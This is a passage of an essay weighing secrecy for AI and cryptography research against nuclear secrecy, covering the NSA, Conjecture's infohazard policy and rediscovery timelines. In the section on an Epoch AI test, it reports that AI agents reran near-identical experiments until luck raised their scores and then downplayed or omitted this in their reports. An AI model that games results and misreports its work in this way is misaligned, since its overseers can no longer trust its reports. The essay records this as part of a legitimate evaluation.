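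Goldwasser welcomed closer coordination between AI companies and security agencies, and thought researchers should disclose dangerous findings responsibly, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she distinguished caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. Mathematical knowledge is not confined to one country or a few laboratories, so a country that stops looking for weaknesses may learn of its own later than its enemies do. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as she disclosed, but her argument is close to the one academic cryptographers made in the 1970s.

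OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in the joint statement and said they test their models' code-breaking abilities partly to give defenders time to act. They cooperated with the government but were evidently uneasy about a long pause. Others were blunter. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

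Supporters can answer that the NSA needs to keep the attacks out of hostile hands only until enough users have changed their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own changeover from several years away to the first half of 2027. Secrecy about the attacks therefore has a definite purpose and a rough date by which much of it should be achieved, while a capabilities idea has no such date. The argument is weaker for messages that adversaries have already copied, since no later upgrade will protect them.

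Supporters of state control can also point to theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If American companies are ahead and their security is weak, stealing their discoveries may be a rival's quickest way to obtain the attack. This is the best argument for pausing research as well as publication, since nobody can steal a result that hasn't been found. But it depends on how far ahead the companies are and how well they guard their files, and outsiders can't check either.

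Altman expects many models around the world to become very good at mathematics and to find serious flaws in today's cryptography. He did not claim that government control could keep the mathematics secret. His case for it was about who learns of a flaw first and how quickly the fixes arrive, so the government could still be useful even if Soghoian is right about the monopoly.

The government also had to reveal part of the secret to use the time it had gained. Defenders won't replace their systems without a reason, and every foreign laboratory learned from the warning of 2 December that there was something worth looking for. Bostrom had warned of this hazard. Caputo and colleagues described officials and companies struggling to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

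Another answer to Soghoian is to include foreign governments in the controls. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft international treaty that would restrict some AI research. Its 2018 nondisclosure policy had bound only its own staff, but MIRI was now asking states to limit what everyone may study. If the countries with the strongest AI industries all accepted the same limits, their researchers would have less reason to fear that rivals abroad were pressing ahead.

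A treaty on AI research would be hard to draft and harder to enforce. Negotiators would have to describe the work they want to forbid, and a precise description would reveal which ideas experts consider powerful. Inspectors would also need something physical to inspect. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear agreements work because their members control plutonium and enriched uranium, and no one can build a nuclear weapon without one of them. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which smugglers have already carried past export controls. The essay instead proposes relying on standards bodies and existing regulators. That might make AI products safer, but it would not help much when publishing an idea is itself the danger.

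### Whether the NSA should be the one to decide

The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It should help people fix a weakness in a common cipher, but it could also use that weakness to read other countries' messages. Soghoian, quoted in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), said that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". A compulsory first look would sharpen this conflict, because the agency could learn of a flaw before the people who depended on the cipher.

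Past cases give the worry some support. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalled the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually dropped the plan. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, partly by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm. Castro concluded that outside researchers need to stay free to look for weaknesses, including any that a government has overlooked or introduced.

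VandeHei justified the arrangement by describing the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and deal with a sudden encryption crisis. He called it smart and proactive, but he also compared it to a secret regulatory regime and admitted that he could not tell why officials kept it hidden. That secrecy weakens the democratic argument for state control, since voters can't hold a government to account for decisions they never hear about.

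In this case the agency seems to have acted mainly as a defender. It urged organisations that run national security systems to stop using the vulnerable encryption at once. It would have had less reason to draw attention to the flaws if it mainly wanted to exploit them. But it might have given the same advice if it expected Chinese laboratories to find them within months.

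## What law and clearances provide that private promises do not

In late 2026, the NSA was reportedly considering security clearances for cryptographers. Such clearances have been routine in American nuclear weapons work since the 1940s. Few private groups have written down their rules, and the most detailed set is the infohazard policy Conjecture published in 2022.

| | Restricted Data (US law) | Conjecture's 2022 policy |
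|---|---|---|
| What counts as secret | All data on nuclear weapons, on making plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using them for energy, unless the government has declassified it | Projects and ideas that might make AI systems stronger |
| Who is bound | Anyone who has the data, including someone who worked it out alone | Employees, interns and collaborators |
| Who admits people | A government agency, after a background investigation | Project members and the company's infohazard coordinator |
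| Penalties | Fines, prison (for life in the worst cases) and court orders against publication | Dismissal and a ruined reputation |
| Who reviews decisions | Hearing officers, courts, Congress and scientific advisers | The coordinator, the staff at quarterly meetings, and sometimes trusted outsiders |
| How secrecy ends | Officials declassify the data; there is no expiry date | Every project member agrees and most of the trusted outsiders approve; there is no expiry date |

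### How nuclear information becomes secret

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is declassified data. Officials must leave an ordinary military document unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. By contrast, a new fact about bomb design is secret without anyone having to judge the need, and it stays secret until an official decides otherwise. People therefore call such information "born secret", although the phrase isn't in the Act.

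MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy had a structure similar to the nuclear rule's, but it covered only what MIRI's own staff discovered. The nuclear rule also binds people who never promised secrecy.

The government has rarely used this power against private inventors. The most recent case was in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. The Department of Energy classified parts of an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium. The federation called the policy constitutionally questionable, and no appeals court has ruled on it.

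People who need Restricted Data for their work must get a clearance. The Department of Energy's main clearance is the Q, and its L clearance covers less sensitive material. Investigators check an applicant's criminal record, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. To revoke a clearance, the department must give its reasons in writing, and the holder can ask for a hearing and then appeal.

Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect. These penalties apply to anyone who has the data, lawfully or not, so they cover journalists as well as engineers. Government staff and contractors, past or present, also risk a fine of up to $12,500 for knowingly disclosing the data to an unauthorised person, whatever their motive.

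The attorney general can also ask a judge to stop a disclosure before it happens. The government used this power against Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article in 1979 but dropped the case six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper had printed a letter describing much the same ideas.

The Act bars patents on devices useful only in atomic weapons, but their inventors can apply to the government for an award. In 1940, Leo Szilard wanted a similar fund for young physicists who gave up publishing. AI safety groups also ask researchers to give up publishing, but they have no such fund.

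### How Conjecture's policy worked

Conjecture limited its policy to information that could speed up the development of human-level AI. It explicitly excluded anything that was merely bad for the company's image, much as the executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide embarrassments. Staff were also supposed to hide the company's use of, or interest in, published techniques for training neural networks faster, because outsiders might take that interest as a recommendation. Similarly, the Department of Energy tells people with clearances not to comment when nuclear secrets appear in the press, because a confirmation or denial would show readers which accounts to trust.

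Every project was secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project. A private project was open to whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Anyone could know about a public project, and staff had to assume they could never take the information back.

Each secret or private project at Conjecture had an access document listing who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. Conjecture applied these restrictions to whole projects because staff can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred, and it accepted that this would hide some harmless material. Staff were to share secrets by word of mouth where possible and to be careful with Google Docs, which keep deleted text in old versions. They could say that they worked on a secret project but nothing more about it. Jessica Taylor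 thought MIRI should have let its researchers say that much.

Any member of a secret project could propose a newcomer. The project leader and the other members could object, and the infohazard coordinator settled disagreements and could veto someone even if every member wanted them. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. Conjecture told staff to assume that an idea was dangerous until they had checked, which is closer to the nuclear rule than to the rule for ordinary military documents.

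Under Conjecture's policy, publishing a private project required agreement from all its members and from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting the outsiders when it posted the policy, and its provisional list included the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. They could have caught a mistake about whether an idea was dangerous, but were less likely to question whether their field was too cautious. The rule also gave every project member a permanent veto over publication, which Gregory Breit's committee in 1940 did not have.

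Employees signed nondisclosure agreements, and the company promised to dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior executives. It treated honest mistakes leniently and asked staff to report them quickly. That was sensible, because people who expect punishment for a mistake tend to hide it.

The coordinator was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, who knew all the company's secrets, could refuse newcomers access to them, and decided whether a leaker had acted deliberately. The people who shared the secret could see how he decided. If Leahy was suspected, the next executive in line would judge the case, and the company might ask outsiders to review it. Someone accused of leaking Restricted Data faces the FBI, a prosecutor, a judge and a jury, none of whom work for the department whose secret got out. A company of thirty people can't provide that separation, even if its chief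 executive is scrupulous.

### Reputation and its limits

Conjecture admitted that trust between organisations rested mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished". It thought this was enough while the field was small. A young alignment researcher hoping to work for one of a handful of employers had a lot to lose. The threat is much weaker against someone leaving for a large AI company, where knowing how to train models faster is an advantage.

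The nondisclosure agreements gave Conjecture some legal protection. It was a London company, and English courts can order people to keep a confidence, sometimes including third parties who knew that the information was confidential. But the company would have to sue and explain the secret to a court. If it was too late to stop the leak, it could seek damages for its own losses, but the harm it feared most would fall on everyone else. The agreements also would not bind a researcher who reached the same idea independently.

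Conjecture's advice to staff considers an employee at a conference who hears a stranger talking openly about an idea very like one of the company's secrets. The employee should approach the stranger only if confident of not giving anything away, and otherwise should consult the coordinator. The coordinator could try to persuade the stranger to stop, but that might confirm that the idea was valuable. If the stranger were talking about a new way to trigger a hydrogen bomb, the government could send the FBI and ask for an injunction. This would also confirm the idea's value, as it did with Morland, but the government could compel the stranger to stop.

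Conjecture's policy is probably no longer in force in practice, since Leahy announced in March 2026 that the company was drawing to a close. The company kept its own copy, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), on its website until at least the end of 2024. That copy gave job titles instead of the names of Leahy's successors and left out the list of possible outside reviewers. Leahy is now the US executive director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for government action on superintelligent AI.

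The published policy had no plan for the company's closure. Former employees may still feel bound by their promises, and their agreements may still apply, but it is unclear who would now decide whether an old secret is safe to publish. When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, it transferred the commission's secrets to successor agencies, along with the duty to protect and review them.

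### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture justified its access lists with a short calculation. If each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of keeping every secret, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is *p*ⁿ. For thirty people, that is about 74 per cent if each is 99 per cent reliable, 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, and 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable.

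For a 90 per cent chance that none of the thirty leaks, each would have to be about 99.65 per cent reliable (0.9965³⁰ is about 0.9), which allows roughly one leaker in every 285 people. No employer can measure reliability that precisely, and a firm of thirty could go years without finding out whether its staff met that standard or were only 99 per cent reliable.

Telling fewer people a secret is easier than making each person more reliable. Ten people who are each 99 per cent reliable have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret. If a company divided thirty such employees into three groups of ten and gave each group its own secret, each secret would be safer than if all thirty knew it. But the chance that nothing leaked would be 74 per cent either way, because all thirty would have something to leak. Access lists limit how much a leaker can reveal, but don't make anyone less likely to leak.

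The assumption that people behave independently matters a great deal. Without it, if thirty people each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do could be anything from 70 per cent, if no two would ever leak in the same circumstances, to 99 per cent, if they would only ever leak together. At 95 per cent each, the range is zero to 95 per cent, and the 21 per cent that independence gives is towards the low end.

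Conjecture warned that stressed or isolated employees were more likely to talk. Most of its staff were young immigrants who socialised largely with their colleagues, so a funding crisis or a bitter argument would have affected nearly all of them at once. This is a reason to expect them to fail together. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well and everyone is 99 per cent reliable, and a 20 per cent chance that things go badly and everyone is 79 per cent reliable. Average reliability is still 95 per cent, but the chance that all thirty keep quiet is about 59 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if they failed independently. Nearly all of the 59 per cent comes from the case where things go well, because a leak is almost certain when they go badly.

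If these figures are roughly right, keeping staff satisfied may protect secrets better than another rule about documents. Conjecture also saw this, and considered mixing secret and open work and letting employees tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret project so that they had someone to talk to. It wrote that it should avoid hiring people who found secrecy difficult, but admitted that most people can't predict how they will cope.

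A group becomes less likely to keep a secret as time passes. Conjecture did not say what period its percentages cover. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret for a year, thirty people have only about a 5 per cent chance of all keeping it for ten years.

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, for which the formula gives practically zero at any believable level of reliability. General Groves dealt with this by telling most of them almost nothing. Background checks and the threat of prison presumably made the rest more careful, but had little effect on people who thought they were doing right. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both communists, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. A British court sentenced Fuchs to fourteen years in prison. Hall was never charged, partly because the evidence came from Soviet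 cables, and using it in a public trial would have revealed that American codebreakers could read them.

### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published Henry Smyth's official history of the bomb project, which became known as the Smyth Report. Groves, who had commissioned it, generally opposed openness. But tens of thousands of people were about to leave the project, reporters were asking them questions, and without an official account they could not easily tell which facts were still secret. The report's supporters also thought that citizens of a democracy should know something about the weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway.

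Smyth worked under written rules about what he could include in his report. A fact had to be reasonably safe to release, and it had to either help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It could count as safe if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if about fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The last rule was an attempt to estimate how long independent discovery would take, and to stop guarding facts that others would soon find.

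In his foreword to the 1945 Smyth Report, Groves wrote that it contained all the scientific information the government could release at the time. He warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Physicists could now lecture on anything in the report without asking anyone, and they knew they needed permission to go beyond it.

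Soviet scientists and engineers benefited too. They used the report as a general guide to separating uranium isotopes and as a list of problems to solve, while spies supplied some of what Smyth had left out. Groves had concentrated on protecting the most technical details and probably underestimated how much time a rival could save by knowing the broad outline.

Wellerstein, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that officials can use such releases to defend the secrecy of everything else, so that "disclosure could be a form of control as well." That seems a fair description of Groves's foreword. This also explains why the report was useful to people who had no wish to control anyone, since a clear limit makes it easier to talk freely within that limit. The government continued the practice, and the Department of Energy has published a list of decisions since 1946 to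 declassify Restricted Data.

AI safety has no equivalent. Conjecture's staff could look up which of their own projects were public, but an independent researcher with a worrying idea about training had no list to consult. Newcomers to biosecurity have the same problem because their seniors' limits are unwritten. A list written by a respected group might do some good. But Groves knew all of the project he was describing, whereas a small safety group doesn't know what the large AI companies have discovered in private. Readers who disagreed with the group's limits could also ignore them, or treat the omissions as suggestions for what to research.

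### How accountable legal secrecy has been

Unlike private promises, state secrecy is supposed to let outsiders hold the keepers of a secret to account. In 1946 Congress created two bodies that were meant to do this for nuclear secrets. One was a joint committee of both houses, which the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The other was a General Advisory Committee of scientists, who could see secret work and criticise it.

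In October 1949 the scientists on the advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. The public heard little of the argument, but people with access to the facts had been able to oppose a major weapon from the inside. A researcher at a small private organisation can do this only if its leaders choose to listen. The congressional committee was a less independent check, because it became one of the nuclear programme's most enthusiastic supporters. Congress abolished it in 1977.

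Oppenheimer's later treatment shows how officials could use clearances against a critic. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who had no clearances and could not see some of the evidence. In 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against him, with Henry Smyth dissenting. But the commission had rules and kept a transcript, which it published. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own regulations.

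Officials have also used secrecy to hide wrongdoing. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients without their informed consent. In 1947 an officer of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed staff to classify documents about human experiments if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Conjecture's former employee had worried that leaders could use infohazard norms in this way. The government had the law behind its secrecy, and many of the records stayed closed until the 1990s.

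Most overclassification happens because officials may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but will probably face no consequences for withholding something harmless. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein found that outside critics who take government jobs tend to adapt to the existing habits, and described secrecy as "sticky". Conjecture's staff had similar incentives, since keeping a needless secret did them little harm and a leak might, in their view, help to cause a catastrophe.

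Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, released a complete list of American nuclear tests and their yields, the national stocks of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and most of the secret research on using lasers to produce fusion. A newspaper columnist compared her first announcement, on 7 December 1993, to the attack on Pearl Harbor. The federation's reviewer, who had followed the initiative closely, concluded that choosing a leader who believes in openness does more than rewriting the regulations. O'Leary's successors mostly returned to the old ways, but they couldn't make the released facts secret again.

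This evidence suggests that the accountability exists but works slowly and depends heavily on who holds office. Voters can elect a president who wants a more open energy department, and that president can appoint a secretary like O'Leary. Outsiders had no comparable way to replace Conjecture's coordinator.

A dispute in 2026 tested the quickest of the legal checks, the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. In June, President Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing some powerful AI models before release. Officials finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reported that the White House had previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations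 from the left and the right asked the government to publish it, arguing that the secrecy favoured the largest companies.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and then sued. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost all of them were blanked out. The pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that making such rules in secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

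The request was of some use because the government had to reply, and a judge can examine the redacted passages in private and order officials to release them. Nobody could have forced Conjecture to release even a redacted page. But the lawsuit may take a long time, and in September companies were already releasing models while the rules for reviewing those models were secret.

Conjecture was more open than the government in one respect. It kept its projects secret but published its secrecy rules, partly so that other people could shame it for breaking them. In 2022 anyone could read what would get a Conjecture employee dismissed, whereas in September 2026 a small AI developer could not find out how the government would judge its model. But outsiders could not check whether Conjecture followed its rules, and critics complained that the company cited them as a reason to trust it more than other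 laboratories.

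## How long an idea stays secret compared with bomb material

Conjecture's rules did not bind outsiders who reached its ideas independently, just as a government's secrecy laws don't bind foreign physicists. A common explanation for why nuclear secrecy worked anyway is that governments were really guarding material. A country that learns how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and it can't make either without large plants that other countries can find. AI safety researchers have only ideas to guard, so by this argument their secrets should not last long.

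The explanation is largely right about the bomb. But leaked ideas helped the Soviet Union more than it implies, and AI developers also depend on scarce chips for computing power.

### Why a design is not a bomb

A bomb needs a critical mass, the amount of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that works in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from the spent fuel. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing these materials, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the project. Designing a bomb takes less effort, and John Aristotle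 Phillips, a Princeton student, did it on paper in 1976.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and fuel shipments across borders. Nuclear agreements can also enforce a clear line, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or extracted plutonium. The United States has pursued arrangements with nearly 50 countries under which they receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Nobody can draw such a line for AI, since a model that helps chemists design medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent.

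### What the stolen design did for the Soviet Union

Soviet intelligence had the American plutonium bomb design by the summer of 1945. Fuchs and Hall had each supplied it, so Soviet leaders could be more confident that the FBI had not planted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. Much of that time went into finding uranium, building plants and checking the stolen data, so the delay, which people often treat as the lifetime of the secret, reflects the difficulty of the industrial work at least as much as secrecy.

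How much time the spies saved is uncertain. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian David Holloway, who reported estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. The historian Michael Gordin doubted that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked their material so laboriously, but he agreed that the material greatly reduced uncertainty. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so a saving of two or three years seems believable. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted six or seven years.

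The design also reduced the amount of material the Soviet Union needed. An implosion bomb uses explosives to compress plutonium, and because critical mass falls with the square of density, doubling the density cuts the plutonium needed to a quarter. The simpler design that Los Alamos had abandoned for plutonium still works with uranium-235. But the Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and separating enough uranium-235 from the poorer ore that was left would have been slow and expensive. The poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen design showed Soviet engineers how to use that plutonium in a bomb. The leak therefore undid part of the policy of controlling material.

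### Chips as AI's scarce material

Training an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and found several proposals to control chips much as governments control bomb material. Computing power is scarce enough that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

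Chips are a weaker barrier to AI than plutonium is to bombs. They have many harmless uses, so governments can't treat every purchase as suspicious. A bomb uses up its plutonium, while a trained model can run in thousands of copies. Once a developer releases a model for download, a country with too few chips to train it may still have enough to run it.

The capabilities ideas that Conjecture worried about would lower the barrier further. A method that halves the computing needed to train a model has the same effect on training as doubling everyone's supply of chips, much as implosion made a small stock of plutonium go further. Hiding training methods and restricting chips can therefore support each other, because a safety group that keeps such a method secret in effect helps preserve the shortage of computing power.

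The damage from a leaked idea depends on what drives progress in AI. According to the scaling hypothesis, developers can eventually build transformative AI by making neural networks much larger with existing methods. If this is right, a stolen idea about algorithms adds little, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that espionage will matter less. If progress instead depends on a few abstract insights, a leak could be very damaging, and such insights are the easiest for a spy to pass on in conversation. Other knowledge is harder to steal, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which problems are worth trying.

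### Conjecture's five examples

Conjecture listed five kinds of information that staff should presume dangerous: code that trains networks faster, new techniques for doing so, new theories that lead to such techniques, the fact that Conjecture had used a published technique, and the fact that it was interested in using one.

Code is the easiest to contain because a company can keep the files in a restricted repository and record who opens them. But a thief who copies the code gets everything, including the small adjustments that make a method work in practice. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, while a training program might fit on a memory stick.

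A technique may take only a few sentences to explain, and employees who change jobs will still remember it. A company can limit how many people know it, but it can't search their memories. Conjecture admitted that ideas are "very hard to keep track of". A new theory of why networks learn would be especially hard to confine, because researchers who understood it would use it, perhaps without noticing, whenever they chose an experiment or commented on a colleague's draft. An outsider who heard the theory would still have to turn it into a working method, so the leak would probably cause harm slowly.

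When a technique is already public, the only secret is Conjecture's opinion that it is worth using. The Smyth Report of 1945 revealed opinions of this sort on a far larger scale. In Gordin's account, it hinted at some paths to a bomb that might work and, by omitting others, at some that probably would not. A company can hide its use of a method by staying silent, at least until a job advertisement or a finished model reveals it. Interest is harder to hide, because researchers show it by asking questions. Staff who followed the rule strictly could not ask an outside expert whether a published method works. The rule probably protected very little at a company of thirty people. If OpenAI adopted a neglected method, the news might send many researchers back to the original paper, but few were likely to change their plans because Conjecture was curious.

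None of the five would leave anything for an inspector to count.

### Four years against three months

For AI, the closest equivalent to the four years between bomb tests is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached its score on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models had come out roughly two to six months after the closed models they matched.

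The Soviet bomb came 1,505 days after the American one, a delay about sixteen times as long as the Kimi gap. The Kimi gap depends on many things besides secrecy, so the ratio doesn't show that AI secrets last a sixteenth as long as nuclear ones.

The size of the gap depends partly on the dates chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counted from that day the gap was 52 days. Raschka cautioned that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

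The estimated gap also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can prepare their models, deliberately or not, for questions already on the internet.

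Above all, a score reflects a developer's chips, data, money and engineering, as well as other researchers' published work. Moonshot could match Fable 5.1 without learning any of Anthropic's secrets. It could also learn a secret on the first day and still need three months to train a model that used it. The gap between models is therefore more like the difference between two countries' arsenals than the time one country took to learn the other's design. It does show that a rival could match the leading companies' public models within a few months, despite whatever those companies kept secret. A single well-kept method might stay secret for much longer.

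### Whether rivals find the same idea

A secret can end without a leak if someone else discovers it. Suppose a research group working alone would take ten years on average to find an idea, and is equally likely to find it at any moment. With *n* groups searching independently, the average wait until one succeeds is 10/*n* years, which is five years for two groups and three months for forty.

Real groups don't search independently, because a new discovery can give all of them the missing piece at once, as fission did for physicists in Paris and New York in 1939. When few people are looking, even a purely mathematical secret can last. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician working for the British government, devised essentially the system now called RSA, and the government kept it secret. The three academics RSA is named after found it independently in 1977, a year after Diffie and Hellman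 published a description of what to look for. Cocks's idea had stayed secret for about four years, as long as the American monopoly on the bomb, even though using it required no scarce material like uranium.

AI may shorten such delays. For nearly fifty years, computer scientists had tried to prove a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. It implies that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, can't be calculated efficiently by adding and multiplying. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that its AI had found, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the techniques looked similar to him at first reading. The results differ slightly. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid takes at least about exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) steps, ignoring a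 constant in the exponent, while OpenAI proved the weaker bound exp((log *n*)^(5/4)). The Chinese newspaper article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported that the two releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs differ at some key steps.

Publication on the same day does not prove discovery on the same day, because OpenAI may have had a finished proof and released it only because Anthropic had gone first. Copying is unlikely, since the proofs differ and four hours would have left OpenAI little time to rework Anthropic's argument. Both companies probably had the result before either announced it, and neither could have kept it secret for long by staying silent.

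There were other coincidences that autumn. In October the two companies' models independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems (Самойлова 2026, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*). Researchers at both companies also separately found the encryption weaknesses that they reported to the government. These cases may exaggerate how quickly secrets get out, because there is no coincidence to notice when only one group has found an idea. Separate groups are also more likely to work on the same problem when it is a famous conjecture.

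Training methods, the usual subject of AI safety secrecy, may by contrast be hard for AI agents to rediscover. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could match a method that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut off their internet access, and asked them to improve on a strong existing method. Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its approach slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and they played this down or left it out in their reports.

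Knowing the published method helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently memorised details of it, scored highest but fell short of the original paper's result. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad experiments. A rival who hears about a technique may therefore still need more work to use it, which is a reason to guard code more closely than ideas.

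The difference between the two kinds of evidence probably comes from how easily people and machines can check an answer. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can tell whether its attempt worked. A training method can be tested only in expensive experiments, where luck can look like progress. If so, attacks on ciphers, which also either work or fail, are likely to stay secret for less time than training methods. But Epoch AI tested only one method, on models that their makers have since replaced. Large companies also have many skilled people looking for better training methods, with far more computing power than the agents had.

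### When publication helps defenders more

If rivals will soon find an idea anyway, publishing it early might help the people who have to defend against it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether it would. The paper responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI held back in February 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version that year, partly to show that withholding it was pointless.

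Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication gives little help to people who want to misuse a result if they would discover it themselves or couldn't use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publication also helps defenders who didn't already know of the danger, provided that an effective remedy exists and reaches the people who need it at a reasonable cost.

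In 2020, publishing a software flaw usually helped defenders more than attackers. Other people were likely to find the same flaw, programmers could often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates could deliver it. Publishing flaws in physical locks was less useful to defenders. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Publishing nuclear engineering knowledge helped defenders least. If someone had published how to enrich uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but no better at protecting their own, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone build bunkers.

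Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

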